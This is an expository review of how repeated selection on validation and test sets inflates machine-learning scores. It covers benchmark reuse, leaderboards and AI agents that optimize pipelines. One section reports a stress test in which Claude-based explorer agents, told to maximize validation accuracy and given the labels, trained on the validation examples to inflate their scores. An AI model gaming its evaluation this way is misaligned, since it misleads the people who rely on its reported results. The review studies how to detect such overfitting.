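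Random variation between runs is a separate problem. Suppose the company's pipeline always solves 60% of its tasks, never solves 20%, and solves each of the remaining 20% half the time. Its population score is 70%. A single run still gives each task an independent score between 0 and 1, so the half-widths in the table remain valid. But comparing the variances shows that 500 tasks run once give a score only about as precise as 380 tasks whose success rates are known. Running each task five times recovers most of the lost precision, but repeats can't reduce the error from having drawn only 500 tasks.

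This variation also gives a search another way to raise its score by luck. In the example, two runs of the same pipeline differ on about 50 tasks, and the score has a standard deviation of 1 point from run-to-run chance alone. An optimizer that reran the unchanged pipeline 20 times and kept the best result would gain about 1.9 points. In a one-bit Ladder, an unchanged candidate would count as an improvement almost half the time on its first rerun and use up part of the budget. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes this luck, but not the luck that comes from the choice of tasks.

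### Correcting the score of a selected prompt

So far the budgets have been worked out before the search. Li and Long start from the log of a finished search and calculate how far the winner's score should come down. They call the required information the selection capacity, κ, and measure it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. With probability at least 1 − β, the population score is no more than

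√((κ + ln(1/β)) / 2n)

below the held-out score. The charges add up over the steps of the search:

- Choosing one of M candidates from a fixed menu costs at most ln M.
- Reformatting a prompt without consulting the tasks costs nothing, and neither does scoring on tasks the search has never used.
- Using the tasks to narrow a menu to a shortlist has a cost too. Cutting 64 candidates to eight costs ln 8, and choosing one of the eight costs another ln 8, so the total is the same as for choosing directly from 64.

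The last rule is easy to overlook in systems that filter many candidates with a quick evaluation before comparing a few carefully. If both stages use the same tasks, the correction has to cover all the candidates, including those filtered out in the first stage.

If the company wrote down all 1,000 variations beforehand, the correction to its 77% is 10.0 points. With 95% confidence, the winner's population score is then at least 67%. That bound is below the starting version's 70%, so the company can't rule out that it gained nothing. If its optimizer instead wrote each variation after seeing exact scores, there was no fixed list of variations, so the correction has to be calculated from the replies the optimizer received. For 1,000 exact scores, that correction exceeds 100 points.

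The correction can also fail badly when the search chooses the tasks as well as the prompt. Li and Long describe a selector that picks the k examples on which a mediocre prompt happens to succeed. If it may pick any 50 out of 1,000 examples, a prompt with a 90% error rate can be reported with a perfect score. No formula can usefully correct for this using only the numbers 50 and 1,000, because the correction must also account for how much freedom the selector had.

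They tested the method on Banking77, a benchmark for sorting online-banking questions into 77 categories. Their 64 prompt recipes combined four instruction templates, four ways of retrieving examples and four layouts. With 64 validation questions, the formula gives a correction of 23.6 points at 95% confidence, and the average gap should be at most 18.0 points. The actual gaps, measured on separate questions, averaged 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.8 for GPT-4.1-mini, with 95th percentiles of 7.1 and 7.4 points.

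Across 24,000 selections with menus and validation sets of various sizes, no gap exceeded its correction. For each model, all the selections drew on the same 256 validation questions and 64 recipes, so they were not independent tests.

Li and Long also propose a selector, SCAR, that reduces the charge. It gives each recipe a probability that falls exponentially with its validation error, and draws a recipe at random for each new question. When several recipes are about equally good, SCAR spreads the probability among them, so its choice depends less on the particular tasks. With 64 questions and the Qwen model, the charge fell from 4.16 nats to an average of 1.34. SCAR's guaranteed error rate was 29.2%, compared with 32.4% for the single best recipe and a measured 37.3% without any examples in the prompt. The guarantee covers the average over the random choices, so it suits a company that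 is willing to run several prompts at once.

Even with SCAR, the guaranteed error was far above the recipes' actual error on new questions. The bound is exact only when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. On Banking77, the recipes mostly failed on the same questions, and their true error rates with the Qwen model ranged from 9.2% to 36.6%, so a recipe usually won because it was better.

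## How much have reused benchmarks been overfitted in practice?

On Banking77, Li and Long's correction was about ten times the average gap they measured. Worst-case theory also allows for much more overfitting than researchers have found on benchmarks reused for years. Two studies from 2019 found that a decade of tuning on the same test sets had inflated published scores much less than commonly believed.

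### New images for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original image sources, repeating the original labelling procedures. They then scored about a decade's worth of models on the old and new test sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
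|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

A model can lose points on the new images because it had adapted to the old ones, because the new ones are harder, or because of sampling error, which is only about one point here. Newer models lost the least. They should have lost the most if adaptation were the main cause, since they came out of more years of tuning on the same images. Each extra point on the original images corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

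The difficulty of a new test set was very sensitive to the labelling process. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos. The sets differed in how consistently crowd workers had picked each photo as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one set, 3.2 points lower for another, and 2.1 points higher for the third. The choice of photos could therefore account for the whole drop.

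The slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because near 100%, a harder test set lowers a good model's accuracy by fewer points than a mediocre one's, even if neither has overfitted. Converting each accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, as Recht and colleagues do in part of their analysis, removes most of this effect. On that scale, both CIFAR-10 models in the table drop by 0.45. On ImageNet, AlexNet drops by 0.31 and the best model by 0.36, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy. That difference could be due to mild overfitting, sampling error, or a wider spread of difficulty in the new photos.

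The experiment also can't rule out a constant penalty. If any amount of tuning on the old images inflated every model's score by the same few points, the slopes would be the same. Recht and colleagues note that detecting such a penalty would probably require new images from exactly the same distribution as the old images.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Most Kaggle competitions split one test set at random between a public and a private leaderboard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

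They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score. In all but one, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. They then checked the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four, public and private scores matched closely. Public scores were about a point higher than private scores in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge (24,532 submissions) and about a point lower in a speech recognition competition (24,263 submissions).

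Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of overfitting with a finer test. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the four largest competitions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. But with test sets this large, even a tiny bias is statistically significant. The test also treats submissions as independent, although many teams probably used the same software.

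Five of the 34 competitions had a public score that was, on average, more than about two points above the private score:

| Competition | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Split was not random |
| Decoding the Human Brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Recordings from only seven people, split was not random |
| PadhAI text classification | 90 | 210 | Small test set |
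| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. But the last three are the most relevant to someone tuning a pipeline, because their test sets are about as small as the company's. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

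Kaggle may also be a favourable case. The private score decides who wins, so entrants have a good reason not to trust the public score too much. Even so, *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in Kaggle's Higgs boson challenge that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores on the platform generally move in parallel, with considerable variance.

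### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Neither 2019 study controlled how much tuning took place, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) did. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training a model. The textbook rule is not to choose them by test score, but some well-known projects have done so, often because the official test labels were secret and the validation set was used as the test set.

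The researchers used CIFAR-10, a small synthetic benchmark called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks, with eight models on each. They did 30 runs for every model. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets, trained the model with 30 random configurations, and picked a winner twice, once by validation score and once by test score, for a total of 36,000 trained models. The inflation is the difference between the two winners' test scores.

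The last column below gives the inflation that a normal approximation predicts if all 30 configurations were equally good and made independent errors.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Range over eight models | Prediction for 30 equal, independent configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 |
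| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 |

The scores were inflated, but only by a quarter to a half of the predicted amount. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. It disappeared on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected, where the configurations picked by test score averaged 86.12% and those picked by validation score averaged 86.16%.

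Rankings barely changed as long as every model received the same treatment, because tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts. Averaged over the 30 runs, the top model on each of the five benchmarks was the same whichever set the researchers tuned on. Two neighbouring models swapped places on MRPC, where they were only 0.30 points apart, and two on CoLA, where the gap was only 0.14 points.

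Comparing a test-tuned model with validation-tuned rivals is still unfair, because only the test-tuned model gets this bonus. On RTE, the language model BERT scored 67.9% with validation tuning, behind two rivals at 68.4% and 68.5%. With test tuning it scored 69.6% and would have passed both, although it was no better on new data. In such comparisons, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival.

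Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing test-tuned models with one another can be reasonable if researchers disclose the practice. That conclusion depends on giving each model the same number of tries. Every model in the study had 30, but a team that tries 1,000 configurations gains more from tuning on the test set than one that tries 30. Averaging over 30 runs also hides some changes in ranking. Within a single run, tuning on the test set instead of the validation set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average. Two ordinary runs differed more from each other, with 2.5 to 7.2 pairs changing order.

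The main limitation is that random search doesn't use earlier scores. All 30 configurations could have been chosen before the run began, so the study measures how much luck inflates the best score, not the effect of adaptivity. The researchers acknowledge that manual tuning or a smarter optimizer could produce larger gaps.

### When tuning ends below the default

An inflated score does no practical harm if the search still picks a good candidate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore study which configuration the search picks instead of its score. They consider every configuration that had the best validation score so far at some point in the search. Overtuning is the test error of the final choice minus the lowest test error among these configurations. They divide it by the largest improvement in test error over the default configuration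 that any of them achieved.

Suppose the company's default pipeline has a true error rate of 30%, and at some point the search's leading candidate had a true error rate of 25%. If the search then moved to a candidate with a slightly better validation score but a true error rate of 26%, it lost a fifth of the 5-point improvement it had found. If it ended on a candidate with a true error rate of 31%, the company would have done better to keep the default.

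Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in existing data from seven large tuning studies, nearly all using random search or fixed grids. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In 70%, the search lost less than a tenth of the possible gain, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could improve test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

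Overtuning varied widely between studies. One showed almost none, while in two others it affected more than half the runs, and more than 15% ended below the default. To find out why, the researchers analysed 14,400 runs from one study that had varied the conditions systematically. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about half, and replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation cut them by almost 40%. Flexible models overtuned much more often than a simple linear one. The risk rose as searches got longer, but levelled off well before the 500th try.

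The analysis also covers Bayesian optimization, an adaptive search that uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration. It overtuned slightly more often than random search but less severely, and one of the two versions tested found configurations that did better on test data. Adaptivity therefore helped the search at least as much as it hurt, though it may still distort the score. Schneider and colleagues report that Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn found on 64 datasets that Bayesian optimization widened the gap between validation and test scores. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap caused by choosing a configuration that scored well by luck, but the part caused by adaptivity could persist.

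### Language-model leaderboards

A leaderboard selects a winner too, even if no one tunes anything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck this adds to the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks. Bootstrapping the winner's score alone can't reveal the bias, so they resample the whole leaderboard and let a new winner emerge each time. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the procedure works like this:

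1. Draw 268 tasks with replacement from the 500 and rank all the models on them.
2. Record how far the new leader's score on these tasks exceeds its score on the full 500.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the results.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

The sample has to be smaller than the original set of 500 tasks. Otherwise, chance differences between nearly equal models on those tasks would carry over into every redraw and distort the estimate.

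The two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The data could not clearly separate the top 13 models. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven.

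To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73.

The correction covers only models that appear on the leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that many models were tested but never listed. They studied Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its organisers let a few companies test several variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about two standard errors too high, and the public leaderboard would not show this.

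Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

### Selection or leaked test data?

Selection can inflate language-model scores, and so can leakage, which people often blame. Allouah and Duchi point out that adaptive reuse remains a problem even if the test set is hidden and no test example appears in training. Xu and colleagues make the same point about the luck in a winning score, which moving to private benchmarks does not remove.

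A lower score on new questions could be due to either cause or both. Splitting an existing benchmark helps separate them. A model that had memorised the tasks would do well on both halves, so leakage can't explain why leaders did worse on the half that wasn't used to select them. For the same reason, the correction by Xu and colleagues doesn't remove any inflation from leakage. It also doesn't account for adaptive overfitting to the benchmark as a whole, because it treats the list of models as fixed.

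Another problem with Chatbot Arena is that companies whose models appear there often collect many of the visitors' prompts and votes, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set of prompts from the same source. The model had become better at the kind of prompt that Arena visitors write, which is neither selection nor, strictly speaking, leakage. The gain would therefore also appear on fresh Arena prompts, but it might not help the company's customers.

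### Why has the damage been mild?

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show little sign of overfitting largely because their test sets are big. If researchers had tried 1,000 equally good models with independent errors, the best would have gained only about 0.6 percentage points by luck on ImageNet's 50,000 images and 0.7 on CIFAR-10's 10,000, too little for Recht and colleagues to detect. The test-tuning study fits this explanation, since it found the least inflation on the largest test set and the most on the smallest. But size can't be the whole explanation, because thousands of adaptive submissions with exact scores could in theory inflate a score far more than luck does.

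Mania and colleagues proposed in 2019 that similarity between models limits overfitting, because when models fail on the same examples, their scores differ less by chance. The data support this. Recht and colleagues noticed that the neural networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors, and the inflation from test tuning was well below the prediction for independent errors. But the low inflation may also be because some configurations were better than others, so fewer were close enough for chance to decide which scored highest. Similarity also does little to prevent overfitting when someone exploits the models' remaining disagreements, as with the random prompt routers.

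Another explanation, from Zrnic and Hardt, also in 2019, is that real analysts aren't adversaries. Kaggle's speech recognition competition is a good test because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. If the examples had been yes/no tasks and a single attacker had submitted that many random guesses, a weighted vote of them could have scored above 99% on the public examples and no better than chance on the private ones. The real leaders scored slightly higher on the private examples than on the public ones. This explanation fits the data well, but it depends on how people happen to behave. The Higgs team shows what can happen when someone automates the pursuit of a public score, as a pipeline optimizer normally does.

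Arora and Zhang (2021) base their argument on description length. Researchers may have seen thousands of scores, but an expert could often reproduce a successful method from a short description of a few familiar choices. If 500 bits were enough for that description, the bound for short transcripts would give a half-width of 5.9 points on ImageNet and 13.2 on CIFAR-10. That would rule out the most extreme overfitting, but the effects in the data are much smaller. With only a few hundred tasks, the bound would rule out very little. Kaggle's CIFAR-10 competition had only 300 public images and 1,634 submissions, yet it was not among the five outliers, so short descriptions alone can't guarantee the good results seen on small sets. The idea is hard to test on people, who can't forget the scores they have seen, but *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests it on AI agents, which can start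 again with no memory of the search.

The number of possible answers probably also matters. Feldman and colleagues proved that an attacker can gain less when each task has many plausible answers, and Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning with two classes than with several. But the studies that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed often used different performance measures for two-class and multi-class tasks, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

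The explanation with the least support is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers, like the Ladder, respond mainly to clear improvements. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their data for it over the idea that the models were too similar to overfit much. Allouah and Duchi's results had already weakened it for benchmarks with many scores. Even on SWE-bench Verified, which has a single score, the median new record in 2025 solved only four more tasks out of 500 than the previous one.

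## Do AI agents overfit the validation sets they search on?

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests whether the top-scoring models from a long search by AI agents have short descriptions. One agent searches for a good model using feedback from a validation set. A second agent, which knows nothing about that search, then tries to rebuild the model from a note of at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. If it succeeds, the note held everything the first agent needed to learn from the validation set.

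### Explorer, compressor and reproducer

Bertran, Roth and Wu gave each role to a separate instance of Claude Opus:

1. The explorer edits a training script, trains a model, submits it and reads its validation score. It does this up to several hundred times. Its workspace doesn't contain the validation examples, and its instructions are neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."
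2. The compressor reads the explorer's logs and best code, then writes a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. In up to four rounds of checks, one helper compares the prompt with the code and another writes code from the prompt to expose ambiguities.
3. The reproducer receives only the prompt and the training data. Its instructions forbid any tuning of its own and allow at most three attempts.

Each new best validation score counted as a checkpoint. A reproduction passed if the explorer's validation score was at most 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms.

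| Dataset | What the model does | Validation examples | Checkpoints reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | Classifies samples with 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judges whether a sentence is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sorts images into 10 classes | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
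| ImageNet | Sorts images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 diffusion | Removes noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predicts text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

In total, 38 of 41 checkpoints passed, and 64-token prompts did no better. In a separate test, the researchers shortened the description of a language model with about 30 non-standard design choices. Performance held up as the description shrank to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, which left no room for the batch size and two other settings.

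The 5% tolerance makes some of these passes easy. Reproducers given a blank prompt averaged 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables. Explorers in the one-bit experiment described below reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so a blank prompt would roughly have passed on both. Gene expression is a better test, because the blank prompt gave 61.8% and the explorer reached 74.9%.

The theorem behind the experiment covers the reproducer's model, since the prompt is that model's only link to the validation set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 32-token prompt, the theorem's bound has a half-width of 19.6 points for 5,000 examples and 6.2 for 50,000. Bertran, Roth and Wu explain that the bound is this wide because it counts every possible string of tokens, although the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. A successful reproduction is evidence that the explorer's own model has a short description,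 but it doesn't prove anything about that model's population score.

The argument also assumes that Claude had no other knowledge of the validation examples. Most of these datasets are public, and language models know recipes shaped by decades of research on some of them. For CIFAR-10, both the validation set and the final test set came from the standard test images, so any inflation from those recipes would raise both scores equally. The synthetic gene-expression data don't have this problem.

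### One bit instead of a score

In the second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback per model, indicating whether it beat the best so far. The researchers ran the explorer three times per dataset with each kind of feedback. On all eight datasets, explorers given one-bit feedback did as well on the final test data as those given full scores, or slightly better.

For the five classification datasets, the one-bit Ladder's bound also gives confidence intervals, with half-widths of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and final test accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The intervals are proven to be valid as long as the replies are the agent's only source of information about the validation set. Agents searched just as well with one-bit replies, but this was only observed for one family of agents on eight datasets. A likely reason is that these agents mostly choose between quite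 different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect without an exact score.

The experiment couldn't show that one-bit feedback prevents overfitting, because explorers with full scores didn't visibly overfit either. Large validation sets probably explain much of this, as with ImageNet. If an explorer tried 200 image classifiers with independent errors and a true accuracy of 94%, the highest score on 5,000 validation examples would exceed the true accuracy by only about 0.9 points.

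### Agents told to win at all costs

Bertran, Roth and Wu then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorer to maximize validation accuracy above all else and let it read the validation examples and labels. They also shrank the validation sets for five of the datasets, cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200. For two of these five, they added wrong labels that reward memorization.

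The agents soon began training on the validation examples. Some fine-tuned on them, some mixed them into the training data, and some switched to training only on them. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the final test score in relative terms.

Reproducers with 128-token prompts could not recover these gains. Treating a failed reproduction as a warning sign flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64. The test needs no second set of labelled tasks, because it scores the reproducer on the same validation set. However, the setup partly guaranteed this result, because an explorer that trains on validation examples has an advantage that a reproducer without them cannot have, however long the prompt is.

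The stress test is therefore better evidence about leakage than about adaptive overfitting. It also changed the instructions, the access and often the size of the validation set at the same time. An agent with the same aggressive instructions but only exact scores would have needed something like the boosting attack, and the researchers didn't test such an agent.

### The gap in machine-learning engineering agents

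Other researchers have reported a larger problem on MLE-bench, where agents enter past Kaggle competitions and win medals based on where they would have placed. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) compared choosing an agent's final submission by validation score with choosing it by test score. Using the test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers.

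This gap does not measure overfitting, because choosing by test score benefits from luck on the test set and would beat choosing by validation score even if nothing had overfitted. If 20 submissions were equally good and had independent errors, the one with the best test score would be almost two standard errors above average on the test set, while the one with the best validation score would be average. Medals can also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny change in score near a threshold determines whether a run wins one.

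The earlier work also found that performance peaked and then declined as agents searched for longer, and attributed the decline to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation on 30 competitions. In the older setup, each agent designed its own validation procedure and reported its own score. In the new one, the system split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to pick the final submission. The system scored every candidate and showed agents only the score on the search portion. The table gives the average percentage of human entrants that the agents beat.

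| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed evaluation, the decline disappeared. Submissions chosen on the search portion kept getting better on the test set, and choosing on the untouched portion instead made only a marginal difference. If the agents had been overfitting the search portion, choosing on the untouched portion should have produced clearly better submissions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorization of the data, caused the earlier decline. They add that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

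The timing supports them, since most of the difference was already there after three hours. That suggests bad measurement more than overfitting that builds up over a long search. But the new arrangement changed several things at once, so the experiment can't distinguish between the effects of lucky splits, inflated self-reports and bugs. In one case, a bug gave a candidate perfect validation scores on any split, so no later improvement could displace it.

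Noise does harm because the search keeps the highest score, so noise and selection are not really alternative explanations. Scoring candidates on separate splits adds chance differences between them, which a comparison on shared tasks would partly cancel. The experiment is evidence against the narrower idea that agents overfit one fixed validation set by using it repeatedly.

### Is the validation split to blame?

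In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave the same language model 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions and varied how it searched. Scores are again the percentage of human entrants beaten.

| What each attempt builds on | Submission chosen by validation score | Submission chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session, agent decides | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
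| The latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| The attempt with the best validation score | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| A balance of high-scoring and little-explored attempts | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Nothing, every attempt starts afresh | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The gap was largest where no attempt could learn from the scores of earlier ones, so feedback between attempts can't explain the ordering of the gaps. Each attempt could still tune against its own validation data for up to six hours.

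Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the validation scores weren't comparable. A single session tends to reuse one validation split, but independent attempts each design their own, so the system ranks scores that aren't on a common scale. If this is right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of submissions, but they did not test this.

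Their efforts to shrink the gap give the hypothesis mixed support. In 12-hour runs of independent attempts, the gap was 5.4 points. It fell to 2.0 when all attempts started from a shared baseline with a carefully built validation split. But the gap was still 4.5 when the system imposed one hidden split on every attempt, which should also have made the scores comparable. The confidence intervals are wide, so this last result doesn't refute the hypothesis.

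Alternatively, the shared baseline may have made the submissions more alike, so that oracle selection gained less. The best available submission's score fell from 68.0 to 63.3, while that of the submission chosen by validation score fell from 62.6 to 61.2. A smaller gap between the two is therefore not always an improvement, since a search that produced 20 identical submissions would have no gap.

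### Searches over whole pipelines

Kaggle-style agents mostly design models that then learn from training data. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) automates the same job but gives the language model less freedom. The language model writes and repeatedly mutates short Python programs that prepare a table of data and train a classifier on it. It receives scores, error messages and a rough description of the data, but not the data or the dataset's name. Each run tries 100 programs.

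Across 611 runs on 67 datasets, the final program beat the first by a median of 3.21 points on the validation data that guided the search and 2.95 points on test data. The final program was better on test data in 586 runs. About 92% of the typical gain carried over to test data, which the researchers describe as consistent with mild overfitting.

The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the test data were not completely separate. The search picked one program by its average validation score over ten cross-validation folds, and then tested it on the same ten folds. Every test example in one fold belongs to the training part of the other nine, and a fifth of each training part served as validation data. If the system drew those fifths independently, about 87% of the test examples were also used to choose the program. Nested cross-validation would have avoided this overlap.

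Less of the validation gain carries over to new data when the search rewrites the code around a language model, often called a harness. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) evolved code that selects which video frames a model sees before answering a question. In one run of 50 rounds, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on 450 validation questions and by 5.0 points on 2,250 new ones. The evolved code still matched the best hand-designed method while using 39% fewer frames.

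Lin and colleagues split the apparent advantage of a new candidate over the current best into four parts:

observed gain = true gain + validation fit − champion inflation + noise.

Validation fit is the part of the advantage that comes from tailoring to the validation questions. Champion inflation is the amount by which luck raises the current best version's score, which makes later candidates look worse by comparison. If the company's best version scores 3 points too high by luck, a new version that is truly 2 points better will on average appear 1 point worse, and the search will probably reject it. Luck in the winning score can slow the search and also mislead people who read the result.

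One experiment varied how much information the code-writing model received, to test how this affected overfitting to the validation set, with nine runs at each level. When the model received only which questions each version of its code got right, plus counts such as the number of frames used, validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy by an average of 2.0 points. When it also received the questions, the records of each attempt and the video frames, the gap was 3.2 points. Code that people had written without seeing the validation data had no gap.

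Their improved system returns only overall scores and statistics that reveal nothing about the questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, its gap was 38% smaller and its test score 6% higher in relative terms. It also divided its effort among the candidates differently, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the restricted feedback. *VERSE* (2026) describes a similar restriction, in which the optimizer is told which validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke but has no access to their contents.

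### Prompt and harness searches on very few tasks

Many searches have far fewer than 450 validation tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. The evolved harness raised the test score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The paper attributes these results to severe overfitting to the training tasks. That may be right, but 34 test tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of several points, and with only 10 validation tasks, one lucky success raises the validation score by ten points.

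A search with a small validation set can find a real improvement, but the validation score may overstate its size. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a search with 24 validation tasks. On 500 test tasks, none of which shared a topic with the tasks the optimizer had seen, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the validation set, which the paper attributes to the small sample and the noisy language-model judge that graded the answers.

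The shortfall also depends on the benchmark. In the experiments by Mitra and Mahmud, prompts tuned on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gained 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on test. On the other benchmarks, they gained 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on test. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three got worse on test. Copying benchmark examples into the prompts can't explain most of this, because 16 of the 19 final prompts shared no run of eight consecutive words with those examples.

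Run-to-run variation also makes validation scores less reliable. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, an agent rescored its best prompt on the same validation tasks and got a result 4.2 points lower. It then decided to trust only consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points. The paper also reports that a prompt the agent had never validated scored 52.0% on a test set, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The paper suggests that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the validation score, but the difference is only four answers on a 150-example test set.

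The largest count comes from *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which compares how well language models improve harnesses. In 115 of 162 runs, the final candidate's test score was below the best validation score seen during the search. If the scores were unbiased, this would have happened in about 81 runs, or half. The paper notes that harder test tasks could produce the same pattern, so it claims only that the best validation score is optimistic.

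### Fewer validation tasks, more candidates

A larger validation set makes each score more accurate, but each candidate then takes more runs to test. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) measured this trade-off in *RoboPhD* with a fixed budget of 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one candidate on one task. They tested GEPA and a version of Autoresearch, in which a coding agent keeps a change only if the validation score improves. GEPA could fully score about seven candidates with 200 validation tasks and about 13 with 100.

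| Benchmark (test results) | GEPA, 200 tasks | GEPA, 100 tasks | Autoresearch, 200 tasks | Autoresearch, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, visual puzzles | 57.5% | 58.5% | 50.2% | 54.2% |
| Text2SQL, database queries | 57.2% | 60.4% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| DocFinQA, questions on financial reports | 37.9% | 40.0% | 45.9% | 48.2% |
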